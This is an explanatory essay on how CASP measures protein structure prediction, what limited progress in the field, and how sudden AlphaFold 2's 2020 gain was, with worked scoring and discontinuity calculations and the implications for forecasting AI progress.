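# What limited progress in protein structure prediction, and what that says about forecasting sudden gains in AI

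## Protein structure prediction and how CASP measures it

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks. Biochemists have worked on the problem since the 1960s. Since 1994 they have measured their progress with the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind test that runs every two years and is open to anyone. The results now cover more than thirty years, with little improvement for a long period in the middle and very rapid improvement near the end. AI produced the rapid gains, which is why they are also debated by people who aren't otherwise interested in proteins.

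### Chains, residues and folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. A gene specifies their order, and the cell joins them end to end. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. Chains run from a few dozen residues to several thousand, and they twist and pack into a definite three-dimensional shape. A protein's fold is the broad plan of that shape, meaning which stretches coil into helices, which lie flat against one another, and in what order the chain runs through them.

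Proteins include antibodies, nearly all enzymes, some hormones and the material of muscle and feathers, according to *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' lay account of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The account also explains that what a protein does depends on its shape. For instance, a chemist who wants a drug to block an enzyme would like to know the shape of the pocket where the enzyme carries out its reaction.

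Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein with chemicals, let it fold again, and got the same shape every time. In 1961 he concluded that the sequence of amino acids alone fixes the structure. If so, anyone who knows the sequence should be able to compute the shape. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that trying every possible shape would not work. By his count, a chain of 100 amino acids could take at least 10⁴⁷ shapes, so a random search would take longer than the age of the universe, yet the chain folds in milliseconds in a cell.

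Protein structures can be measured rather than computed, mostly by X-ray crystallography. The experimenter gets cells to make the protein, purifies it, crystallizes it, fires X-rays through the crystal, and works out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Any of these steps can stall. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) describe a receptor protein whose structure they could not solve for almost a decade, even though they had the X-ray data.

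Solving a structure by experiment was also expensive. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives a cost of about $70,000 per structure, a 2009 figure for projects designed for high throughput. Genome projects produce sequences much faster, and the gap has widened. The number of solved structures equalled about 2% of the number of known protein sequences in 2004, 0.7% in 2010 and less than 0.1% in 2021, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021).

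### Predicting the shape and explaining the folding

People often use "the protein folding problem" to mean two different questions. The first is what final structure a given sequence produces, down to the position of each atom. The second is how the chain reaches that structure, through which intermediate shapes and under which forces. Levinthal's puzzle is about the second question.

A method can predict a protein's structure well without explaining how the protein folds. The earliest published prediction, from 1969, was of alpha-lactalbumin, a protein in cow's milk. Its sequence resembled that of lysozyme from hen's eggs, whose structure was already known, so the researchers built a wire model of lysozyme and altered it to fit the alpha-lactalbumin sequence. They didn't need to know how either protein folds.

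CASP grades only the final structure. Some people complain that a true solution must bring understanding, but Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round, regard this as a matter of semantics. They also note that a correct structure doesn't explain the path a protein takes as it folds, or how its shape shifts when conditions change or a partner binds. Some proteins have no single final structure to predict. Pearce and Zhang cite an estimate that roughly 30% of human proteins lack a well-defined shape, though some of these take one on when they bind to something.

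### What predictors start from

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of experimentally determined structures, all of which predictors can use for free. It opened in 1971 with seven structures, and *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* puts the current total at more than 260,000. The archive's curators estimate that replacing its contents would cost more than $23 billion, according to *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month*. That paper counts over 230,000 structures, which implies a cost of about $100,000 each.

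A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) is a table of related protein sequences, with one protein in each row and corresponding residues in the same column. Software builds it by searching sequence databases for relatives of the protein, often using the first relatives it finds to search for more distant ones. A column that hardly varies usually marks a residue the protein needs, and two columns that change together (coevolution) suggest that the two positions touch in the folded protein.

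A template is a known structure of a related protein, which the predictor uses as a scaffold, as in the lysozyme case. The method works because related proteins keep much the same fold long after their sequences have drifted apart, but its accuracy depends on how close the relative is. Pearce and Zhang report that when more than half the residues are identical, the backbone of a template-based model can come within about 1 ångström (Å) of the true structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues sit nearly 4 Å apart. Below 30% identity, accuracy falls sharply, partly because the software misaligns the two sequences and partly because it fails to find the relative at all.

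### How a CASP round works

CASP began because researchers had stopped trusting their field's results. In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid advances that did not hold up in use. Lupas and colleagues recall a suspicion that some successes were "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others designed CASP to rule this out.

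In each round, crystallographers and other experimenters tell the organisers about structures that they have just solved or expect to solve soon, and keep the coordinates private. The organisers post the sequences online over about three months. The deadline for each sequence is usually two weeks for human teams and 72 hours for servers, which are fully automatic programs, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's current *Questions and Answers*. A team may send up to five models of a protein. The organisers told teams in advance that the evaluation would place most emphasis on the model they named as their best (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*).

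Once the deadline passes and the experimental structure is available, the organisers compare every model with it by computer. Independent assessors then interpret the results and may add measures of their own. They work without knowing which team made which model, and they may not compete in the category they judge. A conference and a special journal issue follow. The most recent round, CASP17, stopped taking predictions in September 2026, and the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) lists 30 November as the conference's scheduled opening date.

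Keeping the structures secret takes effort, and rounds lose targets to leaks. In the 2006 round, the organisers released 104 sequences and obtained 102 structures. They cancelled four targets because information came out early, and the assessors rejected three more for poor quality. CASP began with 35 groups in its first round. In 2024, 110 research groups ran 200 methods and sent in over 128,000 submissions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). Many of those submissions were for other kinds of molecules or for complexes of several molecules, which CASP now also covers.

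### Easy and hard targets

The organisers usually split a large protein into domains, compact units that each have their own fold, and score each domain separately. A single chain can therefore supply targets of very different difficulty. In the 2020 round, one chain of a viral enzyme yielded an easy domain of 382 residues and two hard ones of 141 and 106, according to *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14*.

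A target is easier to predict when it has a good template, meaning a known structure similar enough to copy from. CASP calls targets with templates template-based modelling targets and divides them into easy and hard. Free modelling targets have no such template, so the predictor has to get the fold some other way. An overlap class between the two covers proteins whose only templates are too weak for existing search methods to recognise. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* counted 47 easy and 15 hard template-based targets, 8 overlap targets and 39 free modelling targets in the 2022 round.

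Most of the argument about progress concerns free modelling, since a good score there cannot come from copying a known structure. But results are hard to compare across rounds because the proteins are new each time and the number of hard ones varies. The 2022 round had 39, far more than other recent rounds. Sorting proteins into the category has also depended in part on how well the predictors did and on whether template-free methods beat the alternatives, so "free modelling" does not mean quite the same thing every year. A rise of a few points between two rounds could easily come from a change in the mix of targets.

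### The score

CASP's main measure of accuracy since 1998 is the Global Distance Test total score, GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. It uses one atom per residue, the alpha carbon in the backbone. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and looks for the position in which as many residues as possible fall within a set distance of where they should be. It does this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å and averages the four percentages:

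GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a model of a 100-residue protein places 40 residues within 1 Å of their true positions, 60 within 2 Å, 80 within 4 Å and 95 within 8 Å, its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4, or 68.75. Each residue adds a quarter of a point for every cutoff it meets. A residue that is 3 Å out adds half a point, and one that is 9 Å out adds nothing, the same as one that is 50 Å out.

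That last property is deliberate, because the older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the errors before averaging them, so one misplaced end can dominate the result. Suppose a model has 90 residues exactly right and a tail of 10 that is 30 Å out of place. With the correct part aligned to the real structure, the root-mean-square deviation is about 9.5 Å, which suggests a very poor model, while GDT_TS is 90.

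On Lupas and colleagues' rough scale, a score around 20 means a largely random model. At around 50 the overall fold is right but the details are not. At around 70 the chain follows the correct course both overall and locally, and above 80 the finer details are increasingly correct. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treats 90 as the threshold for success, and many in the field take it to mean "as good as an experiment". Lupas and colleagues set full parity with experiment above 95, but they also describe a median of 92.4 as within the range of experimental structures.

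The natural ceiling is slightly below 100, because proteins flex and experiments have errors. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016) compared structures of the same protein obtained from different kinds of crystal. They typically scored about 99 against each other, excluding any segments that had moved dramatically. The paper also estimated the uncertainty that the target's flexing adds to a model's score, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points for X-ray structures and 1.23 for structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, the other established method. The measurement is therefore quite precise, and the changing mix of targets is a much larger source of doubt.

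Near the top of the scale GDT_TS stops telling good models apart, since a residue 0.9 Å out already earns full marks. In 2006 CASP added a high-accuracy version, GDT_HA, which halves every cutoff to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the model in the example has 20 residues within half an ångström, the two scores compare like this:

| Cutoff | Residues inside | Counts towards GDT_TS | Counts towards GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|---|
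| 0.5 Å | 20 | no | yes |
| 1 Å | 40 | yes | yes |
| 2 Å | 60 | yes | yes |
| 4 Å | 80 | yes | yes |
| 8 Å | 95 | yes | no |
| Score | | 68.75 | 50 |

GDT_TS and GDT_HA share three of their four cutoffs, so the gap between them is always a quarter of the difference between the percentages of residues within 8 Å and within 0.5 Å. Li and colleagues found that GDT_HA is generally 10 to 20 points lower than GDT_TS for the same model, so anyone comparing two accuracy claims needs to check which score each uses.

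Neither score covers the side chains, which differ from one amino acid to the next and matter a great deal to drug designers. The assessors of the 2006 round found GDT_TS good enough to shortlist models for free modelling targets, but they still had to look at the shortlisted models to rank them.

Accuracy on this scale jumped in 2020, when AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, achieved a median score above 90 for single proteins. AI forecasters disagree about what the jump shows. It could have come from more computing power, from decades of accumulated structures and sequences, or from better ideas about how to use both, and each explanation has different implications for whether other AI abilities will arrive as suddenly.

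## What it means for compute, data or ideas to be the bottleneck

An input was the bottleneck at a given time if increasing it alone would have raised accuracy more than increasing any other input alone. Testing this for compute in 2010, for example, involves estimating how much CASP scores would have risen if predictors had had ten times the computing power but the same structures, sequences and methods. Applying the test requires deciding what counts as each input and how large an increase to imagine.

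### Kinds of compute and kinds of data

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that people who talk about compute usually mean training compute, the arithmetic that goes into producing the final model. AlphaFold 2 needed a modest amount. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Inference compute is the arithmetic needed for each prediction after that. In AlphaFold 2's faster, later configuration, a chain of 384 residues took about a minute on one graphics processor (GPU), and a chain of 2,500 took about two hours. Older programs that searched for a protein's lowest-energy shape had no network to train, so nearly all their compute was inference compute.

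Research compute is the compute used for the experiments that lead to a design. John Jumper, the first author of the AlphaFold 2 paper, thinks most of the compute goes to these experiments. "The real cost of compute is the cost of ideas that didn't work," he said in a talk transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*.

Data also comes in two kinds, structures and sequences. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 132,000 structures, while one of the databases it searched covers 2.2 billion sequences. A structure can serve as a correct answer for the network to train on, or as a template. A sequence only adds a row to an alignment, but the program uses alignments both in training and whenever it predicts a new protein.

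The third input is ideas. An algorithmic idea is a change of method that raises accuracy with the same compute and data, but some ideas work by converting one input into another. DeepMind had an early version of the network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. This technique, called self-distillation, uses compute to turn sequences into something like extra structures, and it considerably improved accuracy. It still counts as an idea because other groups had the sequences and didn't do this, but it wouldn't work without the sequences.

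### How large an increase to imagine

A tenfold increase costs far more for some inputs than for others. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, an essay by couteiral, one of the AlphaFold 2 paper's reviewers, estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 cloud prices. Ten times the training compute would cost less than a million dollars. Ten times the structures, at the roughly $100,000 each implied by the Protein Data Bank's estimate, would cost more than $100 billion. So structures could be the bottleneck in a comparison of tenfold increases and still be a very poor use of the next million dollars.

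Ideas have no units, so researchers measure them by their effect on something that can be counted. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the "compute-equivalent gain". If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. Forecasters who work with effective compute multiply physical compute by a factor like this. The conversion is less simple when f varies with the level of compute, as it often does.

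### Why the credit depends on the order

Suppose a field has an old method and a new one, and can run either with a little compute or a lot. In this invented example, the GDT_TS scores are:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 45 | 80 |

The new method adds 5 points at low compute and 30 at high compute. Over the whole period, the field's score rises from 40 to 80. If the compute came first, it added 10 points and the method then added 30, so compute is credited with 25% of the gain. If the method came first, it added 5 points and compute then added 35, so compute is credited with 87.5%. Both calculations are correct. Separately, the two changes add 15 points. The other 25 appear only when the field has both, and the table gives no basis for assigning them to one input or the other.

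Economists call inputs like these complements, because each is worth more when there is more of the other. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), this property determines whether a shortage of one input can hold back overall progress. If compute could fully replace a better method, a lack of ideas would never stop anyone who could afford more chips.

Better methods and more compute don't always make each other more valuable. Suppose accuracy equals b + k × log(compute). A better method might raise b, which adds the same number of points at every level of compute, so method and compute each account for a definite share of the gain. Or it might raise k, the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, so the method helps more as compute grows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that progress raises b when it measures AI models, but allows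 that some of it may raise k. In the toy case, the better method mostly raises k.

Real methods behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues compared two designs for language models, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient accuracy threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Some ideas look useless until the compute budget is large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that, in small-scale tests, the advances it classed as compute-dependent either had no effect or slightly hurt performance.

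People who still want a single share for each input usually compute a Shapley value, which averages the input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. In the toy case, compute gets (10 + 35) / 2, or 22.5 points, and the method gets 17.5. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied this rule to pairs of image classifiers and credited algorithms with about 25% to 71% of the gain, depending on the pair. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also used it and found weak support for the view that compute had mattered more than algorithms since 2014. The rule is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't answer the counterfactual question, since no single step in the table adds 22.5 points.

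When inputs overlap, testing them one at a time understates their value instead of overstating it. Jumper and colleagues reran predictions for the 2020 CASP proteins without one or both of two large sequence databases, BFD and MGnify. Mean accuracy fell by 0.4 points without BFD, by 0.7 without MGnify, and by 6.1 without either. Adding the two separate losses would have predicted a drop of only about a point. Each database can mostly replace the other, so adding either one first raises accuracy by more than 5 points, and then adding the other raises it by less than 1.

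### What limited the field, what grew most and what came last

The bottleneck can change over time. In the table, a field that starts with the old method and little compute would gain 10 points from more compute and only 5 from the new method, so compute is the bottleneck. If compute then grows for twenty years, scores rise slowly to 50. By then the new method would add 30 points, far more than a further increase in compute would, so the method has become the bottleneck. When someone finds the new method, scores jump to 80 in a single round.

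This makes charts of progress easy to misread. The jump coincides with the method, so the method seems to deserve all the credit, although it would have added only 5 points twenty years earlier. A chart of inputs misleads in the other direction, because an input can grow enormously after it has stopped mattering much. Jumper says sequences accumulate about 3,000 times faster than structures. But AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. More sequences might still be what a predictor needs most for a protein with ten known relatives, but they would hardly help with a protein that has thousands. The bottleneck can therefore differ between two targets in the same CASP round.

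### Three hard cases

Using coevolution to predict which residues touch required both large sequence databases and better statistics. By couteiral's account, researchers proposed the idea in 1994, but it began to work well only in the 2010s. The methods depended heavily on the number of available sequences, and some researchers attribute most of the decade's progress in contact prediction to the growth of the databases. Since the idea already existed, this seems to make data the bottleneck. But the methods also needed much heavier statistics to filter out pairs of positions that change together only because both touch a third. Without those statistics, the 1994 idea would probably have disappointed even with the databases of 2015, and the statistics would have disappointed with the databases of 1994.

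A second kind of idea emerges only after thousands of experiments. If DeepMind had given the finished AlphaFold 2 design to a well-equipped university group in 2018, the group's accuracy would have risen sharply with modest training compute, so the group lacked an idea. If DeepMind had instead lost most of its research compute that year, the design might have arrived much later or not at all, which makes research compute the bottleneck. These can both be true because the first case assumes the design has already been discovered, while the second assumes it hasn't.

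It is unclear how far good researchers can make up for scarce research compute in AI generally. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is above 1 when one can readily replace the other and 0 when neither helps without more of the other. The result depended on how the paper measured compute. The estimate was 2.58 with compute measured directly, and −0.10, effectively zero, with compute measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support.

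The third case is a known idea that nobody has the staff to build. Deep learning had transformed image recognition by the mid-2010s, but couteiral recalls that almost nobody in structural biology was using it. The field's neural networks mostly worked on hand-built coevolution features, and David Baker's laboratory, now famous for AI in biology, published its first real deep-learning paper on the subject in 2019. The field lacked skilled people, a shortage that doesn't fit under compute, data or ideas. Economists normally treat labour as a separate input. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, start with labour and capital, add computing power, and then treat labour as roughly constant. An analysis that leaves labour out will tend to attribute its effect to ideas, which matters for forecasting because a rich company can hire engineers much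 faster than a field can produce insights.

Staffing alone can't explain AlphaFold 2, though. According to Jumper, replacing the convolutional networks of earlier systems with a standard transformer leaves accuracy about the same, and the improvement came from many further ideas.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

The ideal experiment would run old and new methods with old and new amounts of compute and data, filling in every cell of a table like the one above. Most of the evidence covers only one or two cells. The table below ranks the evidence from most to least informative.

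| Evidence | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling runs with a fixed method | The effect of compute on that method | Whether another method would have gained more |
| Retraining on less data | The effect of whichever data the experimenter cuts | Whether anyone could have found the method with so little |
| Ablations (removing one component) | A component's value to the finished system | Its value to earlier systems, and its overlap with other components |
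| Replications | Whether the published method and inputs are enough | Which of them mattered, and what the discovery cost |
| Correlation across systems | Very little | Compute, data, ideas and staff, which tend to grow together |

The most direct evidence on training compute comes from OpenFold, an open-source rebuild of AlphaFold 2, which reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of its training time (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024, *OpenFold*). For inference compute, DeepMind ran part of AlphaFold 2's network several times per protein at CASP in 2020, and later found that running it once was eight times faster and about as accurate. Both results apply to AlphaFold 2's design, and an older method might have responded to compute quite differently.

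Ahdritz and colleagues also retrained the network on only 1,000 protein chains, 0.76% of the full set. It scored 0.64 on lDDT, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the distances between nearby atoms match the real structure. The first AlphaFold, DeepMind's entry in 2018, had a median score of 0.62. Jumper concludes that the research behind AlphaFold 2 was worth a hundredfold increase in data. That claim is too broad, because the experiment reduced the number of structures but left the sequence alignments intact. The two scores also come from different sets of proteins. Researchers who had only ever had 1,000 chains might not have arrived at this design.

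Ablations have a similar limit, because the losses from removing parts one at a time don't simply add up to the whole gain, as the two databases showed. Jumper puts the gap between the two AlphaFolds at about 30 GDT points and credits two or three of them to equivariance, a way of building the network so that its calculations respect rotations in space. Those are the points the finished system loses without it. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in language models, where multiplying the gains from separate ablations predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the combined changes produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

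*OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold, a replication of AlphaFold 2 trained on 44 GPUs, averaged 73.8 GDT_TS on 90 domains from the 2022 round, against 74.6 for the original. So other groups could get nearly the same accuracy from the published method without an enormous computer. But OpenFold's developers knew what to build, and they used AlphaFold 2's own network to predict the structures for self-distillation.

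Correlations across systems, such as Thompson and colleagues' regression of accuracy on compute for five CASP systems, are the weakest evidence. Later systems tend to have more data and better methods as well as more compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes a subtler problem. Laboratories decide how much compute to use after learning from small experiments how good their algorithm is. If better algorithms get more compute, a regression will attribute to compute some of the improvement that came from the algorithm.

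## How sudden the AlphaFold 2 result was

Between 2018 and 2020, the best team's score on CASP's hardest proteins rose from 58 to 87. A gain of that size would have come one to four years later than it did at the pace of the years just before, and about thirty years later at the average pace since 1994. Much of the disagreement about how sudden AlphaFold 2 was arises because people compare it with different past periods.

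### The record from 1994 to 2020

Lupas and colleagues recount that in the first round, predictions for proteins without a template were essentially random. Even with a template, predictors struggled to make a model closer to the real structure than the template itself. The 1996 round went a little better, and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed".

From 1998 to 2002, scores rose mainly for proteins of medium difficulty. New search programs could find increasingly distant relatives, so more proteins had a usable template. Physics-based methods did well on some small proteins but failed on larger ones.

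Then overall accuracy hardly moved for a decade or more. Lupas and colleagues date the standstill from 2002 to 2016. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who entered the 2018 round with his own prediction program, counts roughly ten flat years before 2012. There was some progress in those years, but little of it showed up in the headline score. Moult and colleagues listed the narrowing gap between automatic servers and human teams among the highlights of 2006. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2019), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found a modest improvement between 2002 and 2016 in predicting the parts of a protein that its main template doesn't cover.

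Scores began to rise slightly in 2014, then rose clearly in 2016, when coevolution methods started to work on CASP's proteins. The best score on the hardest class was around 40 in 2016, according to AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020). DeepMind first entered in 2018 and scored 58 with the original AlphaFold, about six points ahead of the next team. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 and led by about 26 points, according to Fortune's *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins* (2020). Subtracting those leads from DeepMind's scores gives the second-place scores below.

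| Round | Best group, hardest class | Second group | Overall trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | near random | – | Templates are the only reliable help |
| CASP2 (1996) | slightly better | – | Small gains on hard targets |
| CASP3–5 (1998–2002) | – | – | Gains from distant relatives, mostly on middling targets |
| CASP6–10 (2004–2012) | – | – | Roughly flat |
| CASP11 (2014) | – | – | First slight rise |
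| CASP12 (2016) | about 40 | – | Clear rise |
| CASP13 (2018) | 58 | about 52 | AlphaFold 1 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 87 | about 61 | AlphaFold 2 |

The better-known figure of 92.4 is AlphaFold 2's median over all targets, including those with good templates. Subtracting 58 from 92.4 compares two different sets of proteins and overstates the jump by about five points. The organisers' charts give different figures because they use the best model any team submitted for each protein. By that measure, the hardest targets already scored above 60 in 2018.

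A chart's starting date can also mislead. Our World in Data's *Protein folding prediction accuracy* plots the best team's median in free modelling from 2006 to 2020, so it starts in the middle of the flat period and leaves out the earlier improvement.

AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals was as unusual as its score. The top groups had normally finished close together, and even AlphaFold 1 had the best model for only about a third of the targets. AlphaFold 2 had the best model for 88 of 97, by AlQuraishi's count in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). On some proteins it scored almost 90 while the next-best method scored about 20, which is no better than chance. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of those were for structures determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, where the protein may have no single fixed shape, and three were for chains that belong to larger complexes.

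Other groups improved too. The second-placed team in 2020 scored higher than AlphaFold 1 had in 2018. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) add that the automatic servers of 2020, none of them DeepMind's, did about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018.

### Converting points into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that studies technological change and AI, sets out a way to express a jump in years:

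discontinuity = (gain in score ÷ earlier gain per year) − years that passed

In the group's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100.

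AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 1 made about 1.8 rounds of progress in one round, measured against the average gain in mean GDT_TS from 2012 to 2016. A round takes two years, so this was 3.6 years of progress in two years, a discontinuity of 1.6 years. The runner-up, from Yang Zhang's laboratory, made almost exactly one round's worth of progress. AlQuraishi told readers to take his estimates with "a mountainful of salt" because his baseline covered only a few rounds.

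The same baseline can be used for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 1's gain of about 18 points was 1.8 times the usual gain, which implies that the field had been gaining about 10 points a round, or 5 a year. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's gain of 29 points would have taken 5.8 years. It took two, so the discontinuity is 3.8 years. This is approximate because AlQuraishi averaged scores and the 2020 figure is a median. If the baseline is the 2016 to 2018 rate of 9 points a year, the discontinuity shrinks to 1.2 years.

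Longer baselines give very different answers. If the best score on hard targets started at the random level, about 20, in 1994, then it gained 20 points in the 22 years to 2016, or 0.91 points a year. The flat decade has no exact rate, so the last row of this table assumes 0.25 points a year.

| Baseline | Points per year | AlphaFold 1 (18 points) | AlphaFold 2 (29 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 9 | – | 29/9 − 2 = 1.2 years |
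| 2012–2016 | 5 | 18/5 − 2 = 1.6 years | 29/5 − 2 = 3.8 years |
| 1994–2016 | 0.91 | 18/0.91 − 2 = 18 years | 29/0.91 − 2 = 30 years |
| Flat decade (assumed rate) | 0.25 | 18/0.25 − 2 = 70 years | 29/0.25 − 2 = 114 years |

If the rate were exactly zero, the last row would be infinite. AlphaFold 2 is a discontinuity of ten years or more only if the field had been gaining less than about 2.4 points a year, and of a hundred years or more only if it had been gaining less than 0.3. It therefore counts as a substantial discontinuity if the rise of 2014–2018 was a blip, but not if that rise was the real trend.

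As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend as its best guess after one unusually fast step, and accepts that a faster trend has begun after two in a row. AlQuraishi judged the gain from 2014 to 2016 to be about as large as the gain from AlphaFold 1, so the two fast steps came in 2016 and 2018. By this rule, both count as substantial discontinuities if the field gained less than 1.5 points a year in the flat decade. AlphaFold 2 doesn't count, because the trend was already steep by then.

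The 2016 round made almost no headlines, but it passes a test that AlphaFold 2 fails, and it was a real turning point. The field left its plateau that year, four years before AlphaFold 2, and academic groups started the progress. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hard targets in 2018, took a similar view at the time. Their paper, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, described "2 consecutive huge transformations", meaning 2016 and 2018.

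Still, two intervals are weak evidence of a trend. AI Impacts calls a result "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. The flat decade was an established trend, but the steep one that followed was only four years old in 2018, so a careful forecaster would have put wide error bars on a prediction for 2020.

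### Other measures and other proteins

GDT_TS has a maximum of 100, and gaining five points near the top may be much harder than gaining five in the middle. One way to allow for this is to track how fast the gap to 100 shrinks. From 2016 to 2018 the gap fell from 60 points to 42, a factor of 1.43. From 2018 to 2020 it fell from 42 to 13, a factor of 3.23. At the earlier pace, the second reduction would have taken 3.3 rounds, or 6.6 years. It actually took 2 years, so the discontinuity is 4.6 years, compared with 1.2 years when the same baseline is used with plain points.

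The result also depends on the assumed maximum score. In earlier rounds, scores for the easiest proteins levelled off at about 90, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues took as roughly the practical limit. With a ceiling of 90, the distance to the ceiling shrinks from 50 to 32 and then to 3, which gives a discontinuity of 8.6 years. That ceiling is certainly too low, since about two thirds of the targets in 2020 scored above it. The true figure under this approach is probably between 4.6 and 8.6 years, well above the straight-line answer but below ten.

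Kryshtafovych and colleagues reviewed the 2024 round and found that the share of structures predicted to within 1 Å of experiment had not risen further over the last three rounds. They think predictions have come as close as the experiments allow. A score with a ceiling has to flatten eventually, so the plateau after 2020 is no evidence about whether the underlying methods stopped improving.

By some other measures, the biggest gain came earlier, or there was no big gain. Contact precision is the share of predicted contacts between residues that turn out to be real. It stayed at about 20% for many years, then reached 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The organisers described the 2016 gain as one of the largest in any CASP measure, and several groups did similarly well in 2018. Since 2006, CASP has also scored whether predicted models can help crystallographers solve structures from X-ray data.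 *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) reports steady progress on this measure in every round.

McCoy and colleagues also report the statistic that spread most widely in 2020, that AlphaFold 2's ranking score was two to three times that of the next group. CASP builds this score from Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model lies above the average for its target. A large total means a team beat the others in that round by a wide margin. It can't be converted into years of progress, because the average changes every round.

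How sudden the result looks depends at least as much on the class of protein as on the measure. For the easiest targets, Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw no apparent improvement between 2014 and 2018. In 2020 the best models' scores on such proteins rose from about 90 to about 95. Dividing those five points by an earlier rate close to zero gives an enormous number of years of progress, even though few biologists would have noticed the difference. On the hardest targets the gain was almost six times larger, but the same calculation gives only a few years. Years of progress are therefore a poor unit wherever the earlier trend was nearly flat.

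CASP targets also tend to be difficult. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a review of the system, notes that a newly solved structure picked at random would usually be easier to predict than most of them. Before 2020, a biologist with an ordinary protein could often get a decent model from a template, so for that person the jump was smaller than 29 points.

### What forecasters expected

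The calculations above put AlphaFold 2 a few years ahead of the recent trend. AlQuraishi, who worked in the field, was more surprised than they would suggest. In December 2018 he wrote that if the trend including AlphaFold 1 continued, the mean score on free modelling targets would reach about 85 after two more rounds, in 2022. He added that nobody had any real reason to expect this without new conceptual breakthroughs. AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87 on those targets in 2020, one round early.

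He had privately been more pessimistic. In 2020 he admitted that he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. When he first heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was about 80. The actual median over all targets was 92.4, about seven to nine years ahead of his private forecast. He wrote that he had never expected "to see a scientific advance so rapid" and compared it to having the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012.

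The result surprised AlQuraishi more than a straight-line extrapolation would suggest, because he expected the step from 75 to 90 to be much harder than the step from 45 to 60. He thought that the last details might even require simulating the physics of the atoms. Among free modelling targets, only about 30% of the best models scored above 90 in 2020, so predictions for the hardest proteins had not fully reached the milestone he had set for the late 2020s. Some of that shortfall may come from the experiments, because the hardest proteins also tend to have the lowest-quality experimental data.

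Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. From early 2019, its forecasters gave a chance of more than 80% on the question "Will there be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031?" If the chance was the same in each of the twelve years, 80% by the end of 2030 means about 13% a year, and about 24% by the end of 2020. On that assumption, the forecasters thought a breakthrough was likely before 2031 but unlikely by the end of 2020.

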